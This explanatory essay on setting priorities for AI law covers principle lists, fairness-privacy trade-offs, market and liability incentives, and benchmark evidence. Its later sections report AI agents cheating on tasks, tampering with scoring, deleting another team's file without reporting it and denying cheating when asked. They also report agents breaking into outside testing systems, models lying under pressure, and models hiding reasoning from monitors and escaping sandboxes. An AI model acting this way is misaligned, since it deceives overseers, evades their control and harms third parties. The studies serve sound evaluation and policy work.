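# Which principles should anchor AI law: setting regulatory priorities for beneficial AI

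## Why must AI law choose among principles?

Artificial intelligence law consists of the statutes, regulations and court rulings that govern how people and organisations build, sell and use AI systems. Much of it aims at beneficial AI, meaning AI that is safe for people and serves their interests, not just AI that is more capable. Governments, companies and researchers have listed many properties that such AI should have, such as being safe, fair, explainable, truthful and respectful of privacy. They also say that somebody should be accountable for the damage it does, and that it should stay under human control, which means that responsible people can understand, correct and stop it.

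No legislature can write, check and enforce all of this at once. Expertise is scarce. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article by a mostly Stanford team of lawyers and computer scientists, reports that fewer than one percent of new PhDs in AI went into public service in the United States in 2022. Authority is also scattered. The article lists eight federal bodies that already oversee AI in their own fields, from medical devices to stockbroking, and finds no agency with the position or the resources to audit AI systems. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what comes first. If they don't, a regulator with seven duties and the staff for two will have to decide for them.

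### How the lists grew

Attempts to write norms for intelligent machines go back at least to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in 1942. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) traces the serious attempts to a 2004 symposium on "roboethics" in Sanremo, followed by a European roadmap in 2006 and a British set of principles in 2010. The number of attempts rose sharply from 2016.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), one of the earliest and best-known lists, came out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. It has 23 principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues such as AI systems that improve themselves. Under the first, the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*,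 that "beneficial" means different things to different people and that one can rarely benefit everybody. John Havens, who ran an engineers' initiative on AI ethics, liked the word for much the same reason, since anyone who uses it has to say who benefits and what takes priority.

Governments followed in May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles: shared growth and well-being; respect for human rights and democracy, including fairness and privacy; transparency; safety and security; and accountability. It is not legally binding, but 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed it by the time of its 2024 update, according to the OECD's *Evolving with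 innovation*. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer list of four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas in the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which is also voluntary.

The standard count of AI ethics guidelines comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who collected 84 sets, 88 percent of them from after 2016, and sorted their contents under eleven headings.

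| Principle | Documents (of 84) | What the documents meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclosing source code, data use, limitations or likely impact; explaining decisions |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Absence of bias, respect for diversity, a right of appeal, fair access to benefits |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Security, and avoiding discrimination, privacy violations or bodily harm |
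| Responsibility | 60 | Legal liability, acting with integrity, whistleblowing |
| Privacy | 47 | Data protection and data security, often without a definition |
| Beneficence | 41 | Well-being, peace, prosperity, rarely with a definition |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, self-determination, freedom from manipulation |
| Trust | 28 | Trustworthy systems and developers |
| Sustainability | 14 | Energy efficiency, protection of ecosystems |
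| Dignity | 13 | Respect for human rights, no precise definition |
| Solidarity | 6 | A safety net for workers, sharing of AI's gains |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Neither truthfulness nor human control has its own heading, although both are now serious candidates for top priority. Chesterman examined documents written since 2018 and found some version of human control in virtually all of them, so the results depend a good deal on when the documents were written and how their principles are classified. Frequency is also a weak guide to importance. Jobin and colleagues suggest that transparency may be the most common principle partly because it is a means to other goods and so is compatible with any of them.

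### Why agreement on words settled little

Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines naming the same principles disagreed about what each principle means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to carry it out. For example, a statute has to specify who is liable, but the guidelines disagreed about who is responsible. Some named developers, others named designers, institutions or the whole industry, and they differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is.

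Fairness is harder still, because its definitions can be mathematically incompatible. Suppose a lender's software flags likely defaulters. In each of two groups of 100 borrowers, it flags 80 percent of those who would default and 20 percent of those who would repay, so it looks fair in the sense that both groups have the same error rates. Suppose also that 50 people in group A would default, but only 20 in group B. In group A the software flags 40 defaulters and 10 reliable borrowers, so 80 percent of its flags are correct. In group B it flags 16 defaulters and 16 reliable borrowers, so only half are correct. If the lender adjusts the software until flags are correct equally often in both groups, the error rates will differ. Guha and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that certain definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once.

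Many American companies have fallen back on a rule of thumb from the federal employment regulator, under which an employer comes under suspicion if it selects members of a protected group at less than 80 percent of the majority's rate. Programmers commonly meet this standard by discarding data that correlate strongly with race or sex, but Guha and colleagues point out that those data may be the best predictor of who would do the job well.

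The international texts leave the choice among principles open on purpose. The OECD describes its five principles as complementary and asks governments to consider them as a whole. UNESCO admits that its principles may conflict and calls for a "contextual assessment" each time, within the limits of proportionality and human rights. Leaving the choice open is probably the only way to get dozens of governments to sign, but it gives little help to an inspector who must decide whether a particular product breaks the law.

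### When two good requirements collide

Privacy and non-discrimination both appear on most of the lists, but they can conflict. To find out whether a benefits programme turns down Black applicants more often than white ones, the agency running it has to know the applicants' race. Yet the Privacy Act of 1974 required US federal agencies to minimise the personal data they collected. Guha and colleagues report that when a presidential order on racial equity later required agencies to assess disparities in their programmes, 21 of 25 cited data problems as an obstacle. Privacy law may not explain all 21 cases, but collecting less data about people makes it harder for an agency to detect disparities in how it treats them.

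Technical protections can run into the same difficulty. Differential privacy adds statistical noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual. The noise distorts figures for small populations much more than for large ones. The US Census Bureau first used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) cites a finding that the method lowered the population figures for Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34 percent on average. The paper also cites a theoretical result that under differential privacy, a system cannot guarantee exactly equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups.

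Careful design can reduce the conflict between fairness and privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes LinkedIn's plan to look for racial bias in aggregate without assigning a single race to any member, and to let members opt out. But someone still had to decide that aggregate estimates were good enough for fairness, and that processing personal data to produce them was acceptable for privacy.

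A legislature that demands both minimal data and proof of equal treatment has therefore chosen, perhaps without noticing, to leave the trade-off to agency lawyers and software engineers, who will settle it out of public view. Guha and colleagues add that such conflicts emerge as proposals become concrete, which helps explain why the lists of principles appear free of conflict.

### Foundations first, or one harm at a time

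The word "principle" has a narrower meaning in law than in ethics guidelines. A legal principle states a general aim, such as "systems must be safe", and courts or regulators decide case by case what it requires. A rule specifies in advance what someone must do, such as run a named test before release. An anchor principle is a general requirement at the centre of a body of law, from which more specific duties follow.

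Some desirable properties, called default properties, may need no new law because people can expect them to appear anyway through technical progress, customer demand or existing law. Chesterman doubts that most of the familiar list of principles is necessary. He argues that calls for accountability, non-discrimination and privacy are largely calls for AI companies to obey laws that most jurisdictions already have, and that safety overlaps with product liability. Of his six common themes, only transparency and human control might restrict AI development beyond existing law.

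One camp in the literature wants lawmakers to establish a few basic principles first. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) contrasts this approach with the usual one, which it describes as a collection of narrow rules aimed at problems that have already occurred. Such rules can miss new kinds of harm, and they will leave more gaps as AI acts on its own in more varied situations. The paper proposes building on negative rights, which are rights against interference, such as the right not to be killed, rather than rights to be given something. A convention would list the protected rights, an adjudicating body would decide disputed cases, and AI systems would learn to predict its verdicts and drop any plan they expect it to reject. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that parts of their argument assume AI that can foresee the effects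 of its actions, and they expect specific solutions to remain better in their own domains for a long time.

The other camp would start from the harm. Guha and colleagues list ten kinds that people want AI law to prevent, ranging from faulty computer code to an engineered pandemic, and no single policy tool suits them all. To address AI's carbon emissions, for example, a general carbon tax does more than a tax on AI computing because it also covers every other polluter. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by the same team, also warns lawmakers not to expect uniform results from a broad term like "fairness" without clear guidance. The team would have governments first collect reports of AI failures and supervise outside audits, so that they know more before they regulate heavily.

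Supporters of broad principles and supporters of detailed rules both accept that specific rules work well for familiar problems. They disagree about how closely future serious harms will resemble past ones, and about whether regulators can apply a general aim consistently before they have much experience. The larger dispute over whether broad principles outperform detailed rules overall has a long history outside AI.

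### Five questions for any candidate

Five questions help compare candidate principles. Would AI systems have the property a principle requires even without a law? Can people repair the damage when that property fails? Can anyone check compliance? Do people across countries accept the principle? Will it still make sense when the technology changes? This set is assembled from the work of authors with different purposes and is not an official test. Those authors have not agreed on how much each question should count.

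Lawmakers can avoid wasted effort by asking which properties AI would have without regulation. Chesterman gives two economic reasons why the market might not produce a property: buyers know too little about the product, or the harm falls on people outside the transaction (an externality), so buyer and seller have too little reason to avoid it. The OECD text expresses the more hopeful view that companies can come to compete on trustworthiness. Some reasons to regulate are not economic, however. Chesterman notes that the law forbids racial discrimination even where it would be efficient by some other measure.

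Whether harm can be repaired matters because irreversible harm, which nobody can undo at a price anyone would pay, leaves no second chance. A person wrongly refused a loan, by contrast, can appeal and get the money later. UNESCO already says that a human should make the final decision in graver cases, where the decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

A requirement that nobody can check will mostly restrain those who would follow it voluntarily. Largely for this reason, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. A truthful system avoids saying what is false, while an honest system avoids saying what it does not itself believe. Outsiders can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the facts, without first working out what it means for a machine to believe something. Requirements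 that sound technical can have the same problem. Guha and colleagues explain that two numerical settings determine how much protection differential privacy gives, so a company that sets both high enough can claim to use the method while protecting almost nobody.

Acceptance across countries matters because AI products and their harms cross borders, and Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that states will enforce a common standard only if it rests on values they already share. The early lists are weak evidence of shared values. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, and no African or South American country had issued one on its own. Later collections are broader. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* includes lists from Brazil and South Africa, and transparency appears in every entry except the summary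 of a 2023 US executive order. Privacy is missing from the British and Canadian entries. All of these are statements by officials and experts, and the public in each country may hold different views.

The OECD's AI principles have kept their five broad headings with small changes, but the definition of an AI system and much of the detail have changed more. Members rewrote the definition in 2023, partly to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In 2024 they revised the principles themselves, adding among other things that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that behaves in unwanted ways. Early rules can also last too long, however. Evans and colleagues expect that the core of the first standards for AI speech could persist for decades. Such lock-in, where early laws or technical choices outlast the reasons for them, makes a bad initial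 choice more harmful. It is one reason why the timing of AI law is as contested as its content.

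## Which desirable properties would arrive without law?

Without new law, a desirable property has to come from customer demand, existing law or technical progress. Economic theory helps predict when these pressures work, and researchers have measured which properties improve or worsen as AI becomes more capable.

### When customers get the property they want

Suppose a law firm pays for an AI research assistant, and the assistant cites a court case that does not exist. A lawyer looks up the case, finds nothing and complains. If a rival product invents fewer cases, the firm can switch, so even without a law the supplier has a reason to spend money on accuracy until further improvement would cost more than customers will pay. But this works only because the firm itself suffers from the error, can notice it, can trace it to the product and has another product to switch to.

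Evans and colleagues describe how the same process could spread truthfulness. Customers who prefer truthful systems would reward the companies that build them, and those companies would compete to demonstrate their systems' truthfulness, which would make customers care more about it. They consider this plausible but far from certain, because customers may not strongly prefer truthful systems at first. The same law firm might welcome an assistant that misleads the other side in a negotiation. Where social norms against this are weak, buying a system that refuses to lie for its owner could look foolish or moralistic. Fraud law and concern for reputation would still prevent some falsehoods, but the worst offenders may care least about their reputation.

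Even customers who want truthful AI would probably get too little of it, for three reasons that apply to many other properties. First, research on how to build truthful systems is a public good, because anyone can use it once it is published. If a method costs $50 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of five companies, it is worth developing, but no company will pay for it alone. Second, part of the benefit is an externality. When AI systems rarely lie, even people who never bought one can trust AI statements in general. Third, customers cannot detect every falsehood, so a company that prevents falsehoods they would have missed has higher costs than its rivals but attracts no extra customers by doing so.

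These problems call for different remedies. Governments can fund research without regulating any product, and independent testing can help customers see what they are buying. Harm to outsiders would remain even if every method were free and every customer well informed, so it is the strongest economic reason for a legal duty.

Evans and colleagues compare lying by AI systems with corruption. Both benefit at least one of the parties while harming society, and both break fairly clear rules. The extent of corruption varies greatly between countries, and norms against it are often weak, even though one might expect customers to drive it out by preferring honest companies. The comparison is good evidence that markets do not reliably produce honest conduct, but weaker evidence for legislation, since most countries already outlaw bribery and it remains common in many of them.

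Public complaints give a rough idea of which failures customers notice. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild, in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, published 3,607 user reports of misbehaviour by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An AI classifier labelled the reports, and each could have several labels. About 43 percent involved overeagerness and 17 percent destructive actions. Only 6 percent involved reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score without properly doing the task, and 1.2 percent involved tampering with tests. Nobody verified the reports, and the rarer complaints may reflect rarer behaviour. But users soon notice missing files, whereas an agent that tampers with a test makes its failure look like success. Complaints therefore probably understate hidden failures much more than obvious ones.

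### Which kinds of AI people would adopt

Harm to outsiders is easiest to see in a simulation. *Norms for Beneficial A.I* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) models a population of 500 people who adopt whatever kind of AI makes them richest. They play a game in pairs. Each player chooses one of four actions, and the two choices determine what each player gains or loses. The games create a small surplus on average. People without AI see distorted payoffs, while an AI system has the true payoffs and can predict what an unaided opponent will do.

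From time to time, one person considers another's choice of AI, or of no AI, and may copy it. The probability of copying is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.1d</sup>), where d is how much richer the other person is. It is 50 percent when the two are equally wealthy and 88 percent when the other person is 20 units richer. To buy an AI system, a person needs at least 37 units of wealth, a quarter of the average in a world without AI.

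The model has four kinds of AI. A selfish system maximises its owner's payoff. A utilitarian system maximises the combined payoff of both players. A "human conscious" system seeks gains for its owner, but keeps a running account to ensure that unaided opponents do no worse on average than they would against another human. The fourth kind, which this report calls "better informed", plays the same strategy as an unaided human but with accurate information. The simulation measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when a few people have almost everything.

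| What is available | Share using AI | Average wealth without AI | Average wealth with AI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 149 | – | 0.17 |
| All four kinds | 54%, all selfish | −104 | 370 | 0.88 |
| Only better informed | 60% | 38 | 229 | 0.38 |
| Only selfish | 25% | 31 | 510 | 0.70 |
| Only human conscious | 40% | 172 | 168 | 0.15 |
| Only utilitarian | 0% | 149 | – | 0.17 |
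| Utilitarian for everyone, by compulsion | 100% | – | 378 | 0.08 |

When all four kinds of AI are on sale, selfish AI spreads without help until the remaining people are too poor to buy it. Average wealth is then about 152, barely above the 149 without AI, so selfish AI has mostly moved wealth from people who lack it to people who own it. If AI is free, 89 percent of the population ends up with selfish systems. Inequality falls again, but the average person is no richer than before anyone had AI.

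Utilitarian AI would make everyone much richer if everyone used it, but nobody adopts it voluntarily, because its owner gives up gains that go to other people. Even if everyone used it, one person who stopped could exploit all the rest. Human conscious AI spreads by itself to about 40 percent of the population and benefits users and non-users alike, but only if selfish AI is not for sale. A law would therefore have to keep selfish AI off the market, but it would not have to make anyone buy human conscious AI.

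The simulation makes the strong assumptions that AI systems know exactly what everyone wants, people care only about themselves, and nobody can refuse to deal with a person known for exploiting others. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that reputation could favour more cooperative systems, which would reduce the need for law. The simulation illustrates how a harmful product can win in a free market, but its figures do not predict how often this will happen.

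### Whether liability and insurance are enough

People who think new law is unnecessary can point out that injured outsiders can already sue, which makes the company pay for the harm and gives it a reason to prevent it. An insurer that covers the company will want to know how dangerous its systems are, charge more for the riskier ones and refuse to cover the worst. Insurers can also revise their terms every year, and few legislatures update laws that often. Together with customer demand, lawsuits and insurance would regulate safety without a new regulator. This argument also fits Chesterman's view that much of AI safety falls under product liability.

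The argument is strong for ordinary harms. If an AI system's bad advice costs somebody $10,000, the developer can afford to pay, and a court has a reasonable chance of finding out what happened. The talk *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems* treats market incentives, liability law and regulation as the standard reasons for companies to make safe products. It warns that where these are too weak, for example because buyers know less than sellers, competition could push spending on safety below what is best for society.

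Liability is too weak when the harm exceeds what the company owns. Take a company worth $10 billion whose system has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would save society an average of $500 million a year. It would save the company only $5 million, so a company that considered only its own finances would not pay for it.

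Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could cause losses greater than its assets. Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem, because the company has little reason to buy cover for losses beyond its assets, which other people would bear. Insurers also have limited capital, and they set prices largely from records of past losses, which do not exist for an unprecedented disaster. A legislature could require companies to buy more cover, but that would take a new law, and the legislature would still need a way to estimate the risk.

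Liability works best for harms that are small, frequent and easy to trace. As the possible harm grows, a company's financial incentives reflect a smaller share of it, however much its customers care about safety.

### Which properties improve with capability

Technical progress might deliver some properties even if no customer or court demanded them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by checking whether language models (AI systems that produce text) that do well on general tests of ability also do well on safety benchmarks (standardised tests).

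They took the results of 26 chat models on twelve common tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighting of the tests that made the models' total scores differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's capability score is the sum of B<sub>ij</sub>w<sub>j</sub> over all the tests, where B<sub>ij</sub> is the rescaled result of model i on test j and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that test. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among chat models, so a model that was good at one test was usually good at the others.

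They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100 percent if the orders are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent. The researchers also calculated each benchmark's correlation with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it.

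The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure measures little besides capability. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40 percent as low. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models score worse. For calibration and for image models, the researchers used correlations with accuracy, marked †.

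| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by another model | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| LMSYS Chatbot Arena | Many wins in users' votes | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Little harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
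| Sycophancy | Seldom repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3 | −17.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Few American stereotypes | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal decisions across age, gender and race | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 77.2 |
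| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| Calibration error, text | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1† | – |
| Calibration error, images | The same, for image recognition | 15.2† | – |
| Brier score, text | Confidence and accuracy combined | 95.5† | – |
| Brier score, images | The same, for image recognition | 98.5† | – |
| ANLI | Correct inferences on questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5 | 86.1 |
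| AdvGLUE | Correct answers despite typos and altered wording | 65.5 | 69.2 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same, under stronger attacks | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting human-written prompts that bypass safeguards | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| TAP | Resisting such prompts written by another model | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-optimised strings of text | −28.4 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Recognising naturally confusing images | 97.9† | – |
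| PGD | Resisting tiny deliberate changes to an image | −41.8† | – |
| WMDP, biology | Little knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | Little knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1 | −83.0 |
| WMDP, cyber | Little knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0 | −85.7 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. More capable models pleased users more, showed more knowledge of moral norms and repeated fewer popular errors. Customers notice most of these improvements, so technical progress and demand both promote them, and a lawmaker has little reason to start there. But more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and they were more sycophantic. They also showed more knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues consider that last result obvious, since knowledge of biology is itself a capability.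 It still matters for law because greater knowledge of biology makes a model more useful to customers while also making it more dangerous to everyone else.

However, a high correlation could mean either that the property arrives with capability or that the benchmark measures something else. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral norm, not whether it will follow one. GPQA and QuALITY come from research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but a high score mainly shows that a model can answer hard questions.

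The Brier score is the clearest example. It combines calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, with a term that rewards being right. Suppose one model is 90 percent confident in each answer and right 90 percent of the time, while another is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on a simplified version of the score, where lower is better, the first gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A company could therefore use the score to present a more accurate model as better calibrated. When calibration was measured on its own, it was only weakly related to accuracy.

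Ren and colleagues call this kind of presentation safetywashing. They report that Google DeepMind used one version of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, even though the benchmark's designers had included that version only as a comparison and its scores had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. If a law accepted such a score as proof of fairness, a company could comply by building a bigger model. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. A regulator could ask for the same figure before writing a benchmark into a rule.

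The results also count against predictions that rest on argument alone. The three main bias benchmarks correlated only weakly with capability, although some people argue that smarter models will understand racism better and so will avoid it when told to. More capable models were also slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, contrary to the argument that a very intelligent system would not fall for simple tricks. Both predictions may still come true for future systems.

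### Accuracy rose, but honesty did not

TruthfulQA scores correlate strongly with capability, partly because a model needs knowledge to do well on the test. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate honesty from knowledge. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and includes a "pressure prompt" that puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal.

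The test compares what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. The researchers give it the pressure prompt, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second AI model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. Evasion and refusal do not count as lies, and the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result for 86.4 percent of them.

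Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often under pressure. The rate of lying ranged from 26.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for xAI's Grok 2, and none of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. This may be because more capable models are better at following instructions, including instructions to mislead. If so, the result fits the economic argument, since a model that helps a customer write a misleading press release is providing the service the customer wants.

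### What correlations across models cannot show

Compute can correlate negatively with honesty even if enlarging a model has no effect on honesty. This would happen if one company trained small models and worked hard on honesty while another trained large models and neglected it. The correlation therefore does not show that additional compute makes models dishonest. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning also matters for calibration. In *Safetywashing*, calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in models without that extra training, so turning a model into a consumer product may have made it worse at estimating its own reliability.

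The companies in both studies were also already subject to laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products, and they had reason to expect more regulation. A property that improved under those conditions might not have improved without them. According to *Safetywashing*, companies are especially prone to present progress in capability as progress in safety when the public or regulators are watching, so outside pressure affects which scores they publish as well as how their models behave.

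Rankings also leave out the size of a change. Scores on MACHIAVELLI hardly differed between models, although the correlation was −49.9 percent. Even a strong positive correlation does not mean that a property will ever be good enough. Trends can also reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had learned more human misconceptions, and further growth improved scores only later. A lawmaker who looked at the early results would have expected the problem to get worse.

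### Cheating by AI agents in 2026

Companies have long since replaced the models in those studies, and newer tests focus on agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, one agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

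The rates varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, while two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, gives rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

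The low rates support the case for leaving this property to the market. A customer who pays an agent to fix software does not want it to fake the test results, and at least two companies have almost eliminated such behaviour in these scenarios. But other companies, including large ones, were selling recent models that cheated in more than half of their runs. Customers also had little independent information, since most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests. It is too early to tell whether trackers like Gray Swan's will persuade customers to switch. If they do, that will be evidence that better information can partly replace a legal duty.

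Cheating can also be hard for experts to find. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and in 3.4 percent of successful attempts. In the new audit, 37.1 percent of successes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. The models appeared to succeed at 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent legitimately. The audits covered different models and tasks, so part of the difference between them may come from more cheating rather than better detection. Still, a customer who sees only the final result has little chance of telling a legitimate success from cheating.

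The Dreadnode study also avoids the main weakness of correlations, because it kept the models the same and changed their instructions. Detailed prohibitions, with a warning that cheating would mean failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still achieved some successes by cheating, and four cheated more after an instruction not to. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment. Instructions alone therefore greatly reduced cheating without any gain in capability, but they did not produce reliably honest work.

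The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same behaviour, and some evidence of dishonesty about it, when it gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimum estimates because its monitoring software may have missed some cases. A configuration error made one task impossible to solve. The model given this task kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The tests show that dishonesty persisted despite much greater capability, but they cannot show whether honesty has improved since 2025 because they used a different method from MASK.

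### Monitoring is becoming harder

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another for misbehavior, checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Human control increasingly depends on this monitoring. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make it possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The findings come from tests that AISI carried out before companies released their models (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

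凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes how AISI tested the difficulty of mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

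In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But Mythos refused the task in 64 percent of its runs. If every other run counts as an attempt, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated steps. The experiment measures what a model can do when told to escape and with its safeguards off, not how often agents try to escape in ordinary use.

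Monitorability is unlikely to arrive by default. A model becomes more capable when it can solve harder problems without writing out its steps, so technical progress can directly weaken this form of oversight. Developers have their own reasons to monitor their agents, since an escape could damage their business. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. But much of the harm from such an incident falls on outsiders, and a customer who wants a quick and correct answer has little reason to pay extra for reasoning that others can inspect. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

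## How do irreversible and global harms change the order of priorities?

Lawmakers can wait to require some properties that the market will not supply. If a chatbot flatters its users, its developer can retrain it next year, and most of the damage stops there. But if a developer publishes a model that helps people make biological weapons, no later law can bring back the copies. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how an irreversible option changes a decision. Their results depend on how bad the harm is, and at least as much on what people can learn before they have to choose.

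### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural environments. An owner of wild land can put off building until next year, but cannot restore the land after building on it if it later turns out to be precious. Arrow and Fisher showed that the owner should count the loss of the choice to preserve the land against the benefits of building, even if the owner is not averse to risk. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

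The same reasoning applies to an AI system that would produce 10 units of benefit in each of two periods but has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 150 units. A government can allow deployment now or wait one period.

| Situation | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment is permanent, and waiting reveals whether the system is dangerous | 20 − 15 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| The government can withdraw a dangerous system after a loss of only 15 | 10 + 9 − 1.5 = 17.5 | 9 |
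| Deployment is permanent, and waiting reveals nothing | 20 − 15 = 5 | 0 |

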